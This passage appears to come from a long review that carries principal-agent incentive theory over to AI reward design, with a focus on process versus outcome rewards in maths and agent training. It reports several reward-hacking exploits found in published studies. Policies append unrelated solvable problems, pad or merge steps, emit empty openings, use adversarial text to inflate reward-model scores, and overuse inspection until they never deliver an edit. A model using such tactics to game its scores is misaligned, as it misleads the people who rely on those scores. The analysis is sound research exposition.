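A school could instead reward a broader outcome, such as how well pupils do years later. That would reflect their thinking skills, but also their families, their later teachers and luck. The economist George Baker analysed this kind of trade-off in papers from 1992 and 2002. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, sets out a standard version of the model and credits its solution to Feltham and Xie (1994).

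The teacher chooses a list of efforts, a, one for each task. Their value to the school is f·a, which means multiplying each effort by its worth and adding the results. The school observes a performance measure, g·a + ε, where g lists how strongly the measure responds to each effort and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs the teacher half the sum of the squares of the efforts, ½|a|². Pay is a fixed amount plus b times the measure. (Budde writes d, y and s for f, g and b.)

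Noise makes the teacher's pay uncertain, and a risk-averse teacher will want compensation for that. If r is the teacher's risk aversion, the cost of the risk is ½rb²σ². Budde's printed formula omits b² from this term, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's general version includes it, and the solution depends on b².

An extra unit of effort on task i brings in b·gᵢ and costs aᵢ, so the teacher chooses aᵢ = b·gᵢ. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk, is then

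b(f·g) − ½b²(|g|² + rσ²).

Differentiating with respect to b and setting the result to zero gives the best bonus and the surplus it produces:

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

surplus = (f·g)² / (2(|g|² + rσ²)).

Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1). If the school could dictate the teacher's efforts, the surplus would be 1. A narrow measure, g = (1, 0), responds only to basic skills, and a broad measure, g = (1, 1), responds equally to both tasks.

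| Measure | rσ² | Best bonus | Effort on each task | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Broad | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Broad | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Broad | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 |

The broad measure yields a surplus of 2/(2 + rσ²), so it beats a noiseless narrow measure only when rσ² is below 2. Above 2, the school has to make the bonus so small that the teacher does too little of either task.

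Budde separates the surplus lost to noise from the surplus lost to distortion. The loss from noise depends on rσ², and the loss from distortion depends on the angle between f and g, which is similar to the angle Karwowski and colleagues used to compare reward functions. Without noise, the school obtains a share of the best possible surplus equal to the squared cosine of this angle. The angle is 45 degrees for the narrow measure, so that share is one half.

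A broad measure can be more distorted than a narrow one. If basic skills are worth three times as much as thinking skills, so that f = (3, 1), the narrow measure captures 90% of the best possible surplus. The broad measure captures only 80%, even without noise, because it gives too much weight to thinking skills.

### How influence over a measure helps and hurts

What a teacher does this year affects pupils' test scores more than it affects their adult lives, so the scores contain less noise. But that influence also makes scores much easier to fake than a pupil's career, since a teacher may be able to change answer sheets.

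Some of what looks like noise is useful information for the agent. *Performance Measure Properties* (2007) describes how the theory first focused on risks that agents cannot control and later on risks that they can. For example, a salesperson who notices that customers want a different product can start selling it. A bonus on total sales rewards this, while a bonus for the number of phone calls does not. The simple theory implies that employers should rely less on incentive pay in more uncertain settings, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical research had not confirmed this. One reason may be that some of the uncertainty is information agents can act on.

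The model can also include manipulation as a third activity, which raises the measure but has no value. Suppose each unit of effort spent altering answers adds m to the narrow measure. Then f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, m), and the surplus falls from 0.5 to 1/(2(1 + m²)). With m = 1, the surplus is 0.25 and the school should halve the bonus. A broad measure that nobody can manipulate would then be better whenever rσ² is below 6, instead of only below 2.

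If only the broad measure can be manipulated, the comparison reverses. With m = 2 and no noise, the broad measure yields 0.33, while the narrow one still yields 0.5. The hovering robot hand could manipulate a broad judgement in this way.

The formula for the surplus adds both m² and rσ² to |g|². Manipulation therefore does the same kind of damage as noise, but does so even if the agent doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom say in a note that a suitable cost of manipulation would lead to exactly the same incentives as random error.

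### From teachers to trained models

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday may not mention rotten peas, or a hurricane that destroys the crop. Reward designers leave similar gaps. They may fail to foresee a situation, find it too much work to specify everything, or not know how to turn a goal into a reward that a system can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

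Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and culture supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps in a similar way. People also leave some contracts incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate them. An AI designer can likewise plan to keep revising the reward, as in one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies.

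A human worker has their own interests before signing a contract, while an AI system's goals come, at least in principle, from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict can still arise when the stated reward differs from what people want.

The part of the theory about risk applies less well to trained models, because standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so a model need not be risk-averse. If r is zero, the broad measure in the example yields a surplus of 1 however noisy it is, and under the formula there is no reason to prefer the narrow one.

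Noise still slows training, because it obscures which actions earned the reward. Suppose one action earns 0.1 more on average than another, and luck gives each result a standard deviation of 1. The difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 attempts at each action. If the standard deviation is 0.1, about 8 are enough. A designer can therefore compensate for noise by running more attempts, as long as the errors are independent. More attempts don't reduce distortion, and they may give the agent more chances to find a way to manipulate the measure.

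Rewards also cost an employer money, while a designer can increase a model's reward without spending anything. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses this difference in a theory of how to reward AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. In the theory, rewards can be as large as the designer likes and can vary in how finely they distinguish actions. In training, a reward can take many values, while a user granting an agent access to a computer may only allow or forbid each action. The advice to pay a teacher a small bonus therefore has no exact equivalent for a model. The closest is probably to train for less time, or to penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

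Bergemann and colleagues also assume that an agent can hide abilities but cannot fake them. In one of their examples, a designer uses evaluations to decide what each model may do. If more capable models are better aligned, the designer does as well as if they had known everything about the model. If more capable models are less aligned, evaluations are useless for this purpose, and the designer can do no better than to give every model the same permissions. Both results depend on tests that nobody can cheat on, but in Chicago some classes appeared to have skills they lacked. An evaluator therefore has to secure the test before relying on this kind of theory.

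### How many qualities an evaluation covers

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument directly to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an agent's work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computation.
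- Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do some pairs of tools, because the agent also has to combine them correctly.

In their model, dimension i has a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight rᵢ if it covers that dimension. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the true goal. Their distortion index is

Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ)

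for the dimensions that the evaluation covers, and 1 − λ for the rest. The uncovered dimensions always have the lowest index, and Wang and Huang prove that they get no more effort than they should, and usually less. They suggest calculating the index before deployment to predict where hacking will occur. For example, if a reward gives too much weight to pleasing users compared with being accurate, the index for pleasing users will be high, which predicts flattery.

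Wang and Huang also state that a covered dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1, but this doesn't follow. With three equally important dimensions, λ = 0.5, and reward weights of 2 and 5 for the two that the evaluation covers, the indices are 1.5, 3 and 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent splits its effort in proportion to the squares of the indices, which gives about 20%, 78% and 2%. The ideal share is a third each, so the dimension with an index of 1.5 gets too little. Because the budget is fixed, a dimension's share of effort depends on how its index compares with the others.

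Their second main result concerns agents with many tools. If a fifth of all pairs of tools interact, 10 tools create at least 19 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 1,090. An evaluator who runs one check per tool then covers about 53% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 9% with 100. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

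Wang and Huang conclude that hacking must become more severe as the number of tools grows, but their first result shows only that some distortion exists, not that it grows as coverage falls. If the evaluation covered nothing, their formula would reduce every weight by the same proportion, so the agent would divide its effort ideally. Their conclusion is more plausible for an agent with λ close to 1, whose objective is almost entirely its score.

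In the argument, an evaluation is also a list of separate checks, but one broad result can depend on many dimensions at once. Whether a program works for its users, for example, depends on how the agent combined all its tools. A single number that adds up every dimension with the right weights leaves no distortion, which is consistent with Wahi's objection. Such a number is likely to be noisy, but these results leave out noise, so they can't be used to compare a noisy broad measure with an exact narrow one.

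### Is there a fixed budget of effort?

The fixed budget is the most questionable assumption when the theory is applied to AI instead of teachers. Under a fixed budget, a higher reward for one quality must take effort from something else. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, total effort can grow, so this doesn't have to happen. In the version with c, a bonus of 0.5 for basic skills cuts effort on thinking skills by a third of a unit if c = 0.5, doesn't change it if c = 0, and raises it by a third of a unit if c = −0.5. The distortion-and-noise model sets c to zero, so its narrow bonus neither encourages the second task nor draws effort away from it.

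When tasks support each other, a distorted measure can work better than an undistorted one. In Budde's example, only one of two such tasks has value to the principal. A measure that rewards both tasks does better than one that rewards only the valuable task if the agent is sufficiently risk-averse and both measures have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

Which case applies to a language model probably depends on the task. If an answer has a strict length limit, using more space for one quality leaves less for another. But a model that stops well before the limit has room left for both. Training on one skill can also improve related ones, and it can change what the model can do in the same amount of time per answer.

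Designers could test whether competition for effort caused the neglect by giving a model more time or space while keeping the reward the same. If it did, the unrewarded qualities should improve, provided the model has some tendency to produce them anyway. If the model has an easy way to manipulate the measure, more time or space may not help, because the manipulation was already saving effort. The designer would then have to take away the model's control over the measure, as in the Chicago retests.

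## Grading mathematical reasoning step by step

Researchers have used mathematics problems to compare outcome rewards, which check only the final answer, with process rewards, which grade every step of the working. A training run produces too many steps for people to grade, so researchers usually train another model, called a process reward model, to do it. Grading each step covers more of the solution than checking the answer, but it relies on a trained model instead of an answer key, and the policy may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

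### Similar answers, better working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The researchers used GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the outcome version, a language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. In the process version, they trained the same model to imitate complete solutions written by people, so it learned from every line.

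At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave its most common answer. The outcome-trained model was wrong on 23.5% of problems and the process-trained model on 22.3%. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, human annotators found a false step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the process-trained model. These are rough estimates from 200 solutions per model. Counting only errors that both annotators marked gives 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting errors that either one marked gives 31.7% and 18.0%.

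Some of the errors were odd rather than serious. In one problem, a man called Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly answered 12, but wrote in one line of its working that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models, one on whether the final answer was right and the other on human marks for each step. When they used these to choose among the process-trained model's 96 solutions, the rate of false working fell from 11.4% to 4.4% with the answer-trained reward model and to 3.5% with the step-trained one. The answer-trained reward model agreed with the human step marks more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a false step in simple arithmetic is easier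 than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold in other subjects.

In a further experiment, they trained the policy against the process reward model. At each step, the policy proposed 96 continuations, the reward model picked one, and they trained the policy on the results. The policy ended with 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% false working, which was among their best results. But they ran only five rounds and kept the policy from the round with the fewest wrong answers, so they would have discarded any round in which the policy had begun to exploit the reward model.

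### Choosing among finished solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more step marks at OpenAI. Annotators marked the steps of each solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the reward model of the time, so the model must have missed at least one mistake in each.

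A language model that stayed fixed then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. The process reward model scored each solution by estimating the probability that each step was right and multiplying those probabilities. The top-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model picked a right answer for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

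The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a smaller scale. They trained small reward models on the same solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. The models trained on step marks did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because that earlier study collected too few step marks.

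Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy, which they left for later work. Their reward models only chose among solutions that another model had already written. Even without policy training, the reward model trained on final answers did slightly worse on the easiest problems as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could rate too highly. The process reward model showed no such decline.

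### What training adds

Flaws in a reward model matter much more in training than in selection. Suppose one solution in a million contains a trick that earns a perfect score. A pool of 1,860 solutions has about a 0.2% chance of containing one, and even if it does, the trick will be just as rare on the next problem. A training run that samples 4,096 solutions per update will produce the trick after about 244 updates on average. Training will then make the trick more likely, so it will appear more often in later updates and be reinforced again.

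The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against process reward models for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and whether an intermediate step is right is hard to judge. DeepSeek also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the reward model complicates the whole procedure.

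For R1-Zero, an earlier version, DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and formatting, both checked by fixed rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar check, in which the model puts its answer in a box and a program compares it with the known result, and calls this method resistant to manipulation. DeepSeek did use a trained model to reward helpfulness, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy learned to exploit it, which could make the policy worse at complex reasoning.

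### Three formulas and three exploits

Later experiments show this kind of hacking in mathematics. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained judges that write a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. They used these judges to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and tried several ways of turning the verdicts into a reward.

The simplest reward was 1 if the judge's overall verdict was favourable and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The judge evaluated the appended problem and gave full marks. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. A judge trained to give only an overall verdict, without marking steps, also failed, but not until about update 400.

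Rahman and colleagues stopped the policy from submitting a second problem by giving no reward unless the solution had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

Their second formula kept this rule and added credit for individual steps. If the judge approved k of n steps and gave an overall verdict y of 0 or 1, the reward was

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y.

The policy responded by splitting simple operations into many small steps. It used 19 steps on one problem at update 80 and 39 by update 270. Extra true steps can increase the reward. For example, a failed solution with ten steps, one of them false, receives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and adding ten trivial true steps would raise that to 0.38.

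GRPO can magnify even this small gain because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If the other 15 attempts in a group of 16 all earned 0.36, the padded one would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If the reward were 1 or 0, a group's only correct solution would be the same number of standard deviations above the average. The weight of 0.4 therefore gives little protection when all the attempts have the same verdict.

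A third formula, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, gave each step a score of +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution. It then compared each step's score with the average over all steps from all attempts at the problem. This time the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

For example, suppose two solutions are entirely correct, one written as a single step and the other as ten. The single step scores 1 and the other ten score 0.1 each, so the average over all eleven is about 0.18. The single step is well above that average and each of the ten is below it, so the step-based part of the reward discourages the longer solution even though it is correct.

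The last two exploits depended on how the formula counted steps. Even if the judge had graded every step correctly, the policy would still have gained by changing how it divided its reasoning into steps. An answer check doesn't give the policy this control.

With the formatting rule in place, the simplest reward worked well. When Rahman and colleagues trained the policy with a judge that explained its verdict on each step, it averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when they trained it on the true answers. This was an outcome reward in its timing, since it depended only on the judge's overall verdict, but the judge examined the working before giving that verdict. Another formula, which reinforced only steps whose marks agreed with the overall outcome, scored about three points higher on the three benchmarks used to compare formulas, but it led the policy to write extra steps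 unless the researchers penalised them.

### Averages, sums and minimums

A designer who marks each step has to combine the marks. The table compares four ways to do this, with 1 for a true step and 0 for a false one.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, one false | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus ten trivial true steps | 19 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten true steps that solve the problem | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
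| One true step that solves nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Padding raises the sum and the average, but cannot raise the product or the minimum. The minimum suits proofs because one false step can ruin the conclusion, however many true steps surround it. But as the last row shows, the minimum also scores a solution that makes only one harmless remark as highly as a complete one, because the remark is not false.

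Multiplying step scores also penalises longer solutions when the scores are probabilities rather than 0s and 1s. Ten steps that are each 98% likely to be right have a product of 0.82, and twenty have 0.67. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the product and the minimum for choosing among finished solutions, getting 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

The choice mattered much more in training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three policies. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Training collapsed at update 25 under this rule. The reward model had scored steps that planned the solution higher than steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

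Cheng and colleagues then gave the worst step's mark to that step and every step before it, and gave later steps nothing. Training with this rule stayed stable for more than 200 updates and reached the same accuracy as training on final answers with about 30% as many updates. For the main policy, the two methods ended with about the same results. The paper reports average scores of 49.3 for the worst-step rule and 48.3 for final answers, but its five benchmark results for the worst-step rule average 48.3, the same as for final answers.

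At update 270, the policy trained with the minimum began to write things like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more will follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

They largely avoided the problem by also checking the final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. For the main policy, the combination raised the average to 53.3, although nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The other two policies also did best with the combination, by two to three points. A small number of answer checks seems to be enough to discourage empty solutions, which never match the answer key.

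### Fluent solutions and empty ones

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three publicly available process reward models in three ways. Two were versions of Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimate the chance of eventual success after each step. Tiwari and colleagues used the last estimate as the solution's score. The third was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that looks for the first error, and for this model they used the lowest step score.

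Tiwari and colleagues first edited existing solutions. Rephrasing them, reordering them or changing their length lowered the average score by at most 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both 7-billion-parameter models. Such small changes are desirable, since the mathematics had not changed. Other edits made the solution wrong. Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered the average score by 0.85 with Qwen and 0.45 with Skywork. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered it by 0.78 with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork. They also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but their description and summary figures are inconsistent about which model detected the mismatch more reliably.

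In the second test, the researchers looked for text that would raise the score of a flawed solution. They had full access to the reward models, so they could calculate which changes to the text would raise the score most. Adding 100 tokens (words or parts of words) raised the small Skywork model's average score on eight flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The same text raised it from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to other problems. It barely worked on the larger Skywork model, and it lowered Qwen's score. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that using the minimum step mark protected Qwen, because text that raises one step's mark can lower another's.

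Finally, they trained a small policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rewarded only by a process reward model. With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. Using the minimum had protected against the adversarial text, but a policy that made no mathematical claims could still get full marks.

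To see what the policy had learned from Skywork, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.25 to 0.64 during training, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.47. They attribute the lost portion, 43% of the gain, to style. The remaining gain isn't evidence of good reasoning, since accuracy was still close to zero.

The setup was also unusually favourable to hacking. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve very few AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning rewards without hacking. Rahman and colleagues used a stronger policy and a better judge and saw real improvement, but only after closing the loopholes in the format.

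### How much step marks add in theory

The usual argument for grading each step is that it shows the learner where a solution went wrong. If a twenty-step solution fails, checking only the answer doesn't show which step was wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) conclude in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under a standard condition on the data, seeing only each attempt's total reward instead of a reward for each step increases the data a learner needs by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

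Their method recovers the missing step rewards from the totals. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, added up along each recorded attempt, come closest to the recorded total. It then uses that function as if somebody had marked the steps. With n attempts of H steps each, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n),

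where N is the number of candidate functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The number C measures coverage. For every action in every state, it compares how often the policy takes that action with how often the recorded attempts did, and C is the largest of these ratios. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps means that the learner needs up to eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

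Coverage is a serious limitation for language models. Suppose a policy always makes the same choice between two options at each of 20 steps, while the choices in the recorded attempts were random. If the state records only how many steps have passed, C is 2. But a language model's state is all the text so far, so its last state contains all 20 choices and C is 2²⁰, or about a million. Step marks depend on coverage too, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but the bound guarantees very little for either.

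Jia and colleagues also show that one can build good step rewards from outcomes by rewarding each step for how much it improves on the expected result of some reference policy. This amounts to potential-based shaping with that expected result as the potential. The theory assumes, however, that the recorded rewards are the true ones, so it covers how quickly a learner can use accurate feedback but not how easily a policy can fool a judge.

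Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, found that GRPO already gets some step-level information from outcomes. When several attempts in a group begin with the same words, GRPO in effect rewards that beginning with the average result of those attempts. In one example, six attempts score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.42. The third, fourth and fifth share an opening and average 0.33, so GRPO makes that opening less likely, even though it led to the best result in the group.

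The proof assumes a common variant of GRPO and one update per batch of attempts. In a training run with groups of six, 99.8% of the groups contained shared openings that produced step rewards of this kind. That figure includes openings as short as a single token, so it is a weak measure of how much guidance the policy received. Sullivan and Koller also found that shared openings covered more of the text as training progressed.

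These implicit rewards measure whether a partial solution tends to lead to the right answer. The step labels in Math-Shepherd measure the same thing. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd as sampling several continuations from a step and counting how many reach the right answer. Neither method can detect a false step that usually leads to the right answer, because both check only the final answer.

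### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Training on final answers gives a policy no incentive to avoid such steps. In the DeepMind experiment, further training on final answers reduced the process-trained model's wrong answers from 22.3% to 20.2%. False working rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, but that difference is too small to be reliable. Uesato and colleagues expect mathematics to be a mild case, since false steps there usually lead to wrong answers.

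Cheng and colleagues saw a more extreme case in a run that combined answer checks with double-weighted step marks. At update 361, some very long and repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving no reward to solutions that their measure of repetition flagged, but the policy learned forms of repetition that the measure didn't detect.

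Knowing the correct final answer can also mislead a model that labels steps. Rahman and colleagues compared judges trained on labels from a model that could see the answer with judges trained on labels made without it. In the second case, the labelling model marked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided each step. The judges trained on labels made without the answer were slightly better. When the labelling model could see the answer, it tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

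Many advanced problems ask for a proof rather than a final answer, so the grader has to check the reasoning directly. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it and will accept it only if every step follows from the axioms, earlier results and the rules of logic. Adding true but irrelevant statements or writing in a confident style doesn't help, and an empty proof fails because it doesn't reach the conclusion. The result is still a single pass or fail, but the policy has very little control over it, provided the grader also rejects proofs that add their own axioms or leave gaps marked as unfinished.

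*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly distinguishes process reward models, which predict whether a step is right and can be gamed, from programs that check each step against a stated rule. *LeanPRM* combines the two approaches by using Lean to label steps, then training a model on the labels to judge proofs in ordinary language. Lean makes the labels more reliable, but a policy trained against the model would still be graded by a model that can make mistakes.

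Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, positive whole numbers that satisfy x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴ are hard to find, and in the smallest solution w is 422,481. If the formal statement doesn't require the numbers to be positive, a policy can prove that a solution exists by setting all four to zero. Lean will accept the proof because every step is correct. Someone who understands the problem therefore has to check the statement, especially if the policy wrote it, since the policy could have chosen an easier theorem to prove.

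## One video-editing agent trained on three sizes of feedback

The experiments on mathematics used different models, problems and judges, so we can learn little from them about how much the size of the rewarded unit matters by itself. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers and compared feedback on a whole attempt, on each turn and on each token, keeping the model, tasks and number of updates the same. A turn is one request to the model, which may lead to several tool calls. The longest tasks took more than 60 turns on average.

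### Four stages of editing a trailer

Zhao and colleagues collected 49 films with their released trailers, divided the trailers into short stretches and made tasks from four stages of editing:

- In Content Selection, the agent picks the shots that belong in a stretch from a pool of candidates.
- In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order.
- In Rough Cut, it chooses where each shot starts and ends.
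- In Fine Cut, it keeps the pictures as they are, chooses the dialogue, sound, music and transitions, and renders the video.

Each task starts from a correct version of the previous stage, so early mistakes don't carry over. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films. They tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from the other six films. The agent could view frames, analyse audio and run commands for up to 100 turns.

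The final scores run from 0 to 1 and differ in scope. For the first two tasks, a program compares the agent's choice or order of shots with that of the real trailer. The Rough Cut score combines a timing check with the judgement of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and the Fine Cut score depends entirely on that model's judgement of the finished edit. An attempt that delivers no valid file scores zero.

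### What each scheme rewarded

The simplest scheme used only the final score. GRPO compared eight attempts at each task and gave every token in an attempt the same credit.

The turn-level scheme added a mark for each turn from another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A turn earned +1 for new and relevant information, a verified correction or a substantive edit. Routine file operations earned 0, while errors and persistent repetition earned −1. The researchers averaged three such marks and compared the result with the same-numbered turn in the other attempts at the task. The credit for turn t of attempt i was

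credit(i, t) = result(i) + λ · turn(i, t),

where both terms measure distance from the group average in standard deviations.

One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30, setting λ to 0.5 · (1 − (u − 20)/10)³ at update u. By update 25, λ was already down to 0.0625.

The token-level scheme used no reward. A frozen copy of the original model received extra information, and the agent learned to match the copy's probabilities for every token the agent wrote. In one version this information came from the reference answer, and in the other it was Gemini 3.8 Flash's suggestion for the next action.

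| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Final score only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Turn marks, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Turn marks, faded | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Imitation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
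| Imitation, suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

With a fixed weight, turn marks did worse than the final score alone on everything except Fine Cut. On Content Selection, the agent scored below the untrained model and barely above the 0.478 it would have got by picking every candidate. Fading gave the best overall score, and nearly 90% of its lead over the final score alone came from Fine Cut. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences between fading and the final score alone on Content Selection and Rough Cut may be due to chance.

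The smallest unit of feedback gave the worst results, but the imitation runs that used it also differed from the others in ignoring the final score and using one attempt per task instead of eight. The agent hardly changed in the runs with reference answers, but in the runs with suggestions its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and it stopped after about 12 turns instead of 42. Zhao and colleagues did not establish the cause. Perhaps the copy had little need to reason after receiving a suggestion, and the agent learned to skip the reasoning without ever seeing the suggestion.

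### How turn marks crowded out the finished edit

| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Images viewed | Turns with self-correction | Attempts that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| Turn marks, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 24.8% | 44.1% |
| Turn marks, faded | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 36.0% | 6.2% |

The turn marks rewarded the agent for inspecting material and correcting its own work, both good habits in an editor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these habits helped at first and that the agent then overused them. After update 30 of the fixed-weight run, the turn marks kept rising while the final scores fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or text before it delivered anything.

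This differs from the exploits of process reward models in mathematics, where policies wrote empty or padded solutions. Each of the video-editing agent's inspections could deserve its mark, but adding up the marks caused the harm.

The credit formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose that on turn 30, seven of the eight attempts find something new and earn +1, while the eighth delivers its answer and earns 0 for a routine file operation. The delivering turn is about 2.5 standard deviations below average, which lowers its credit by 1.24 at λ = 0.5. Even if the finished edit is one standard deviation better than the group's average, the turn's total credit is 1 − 1.24 = −0.24. Training would then make the agent less likely to deliver at that point.

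The self-correction figures warrant more caution. They are counts of phrases such as "wait" in the agent's reasoning, which the judge of the turns did not see. The counts were also highest in the faded run, which had the best scores, so reflection alone probably did no harm.

Rewards for whole attempts can also lead to runaway tool use. *ASTRA* (2026) describes an agent whose reward was the share of sub-tasks it had solved. Its tool calls multiplied until training collapsed. The problem disappeared when the reward also penalized tool calls. In both cases, the problem arose when the reward did not penalize the agent for continuing.

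Fading removed most of the problem. The faded run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two runs differ only after that point. In the last ten updates, the average final score on training tasks was 0.394 with fading and 0.257 without it. But Zhao and colleagues chose the fading interval after they had seen the fixed-weight run go wrong, and a designer starting on a new task would not know when to begin fading. The faded agent also still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the one trained on final scores, so some of the habit remained.

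Rewards for steps can also help late in training. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order, rewarding only final answers for 50 updates and then adding rewards for steps. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 53.7% on five benchmarks with this method, compared with 51.4% when only final answers were rewarded. The tasks were short, though, and fixed rules checked the steps. A cap on the total step reward for each attempt also kept the agent from continually adding to it by taking more steps.

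### Why the longest task still gained

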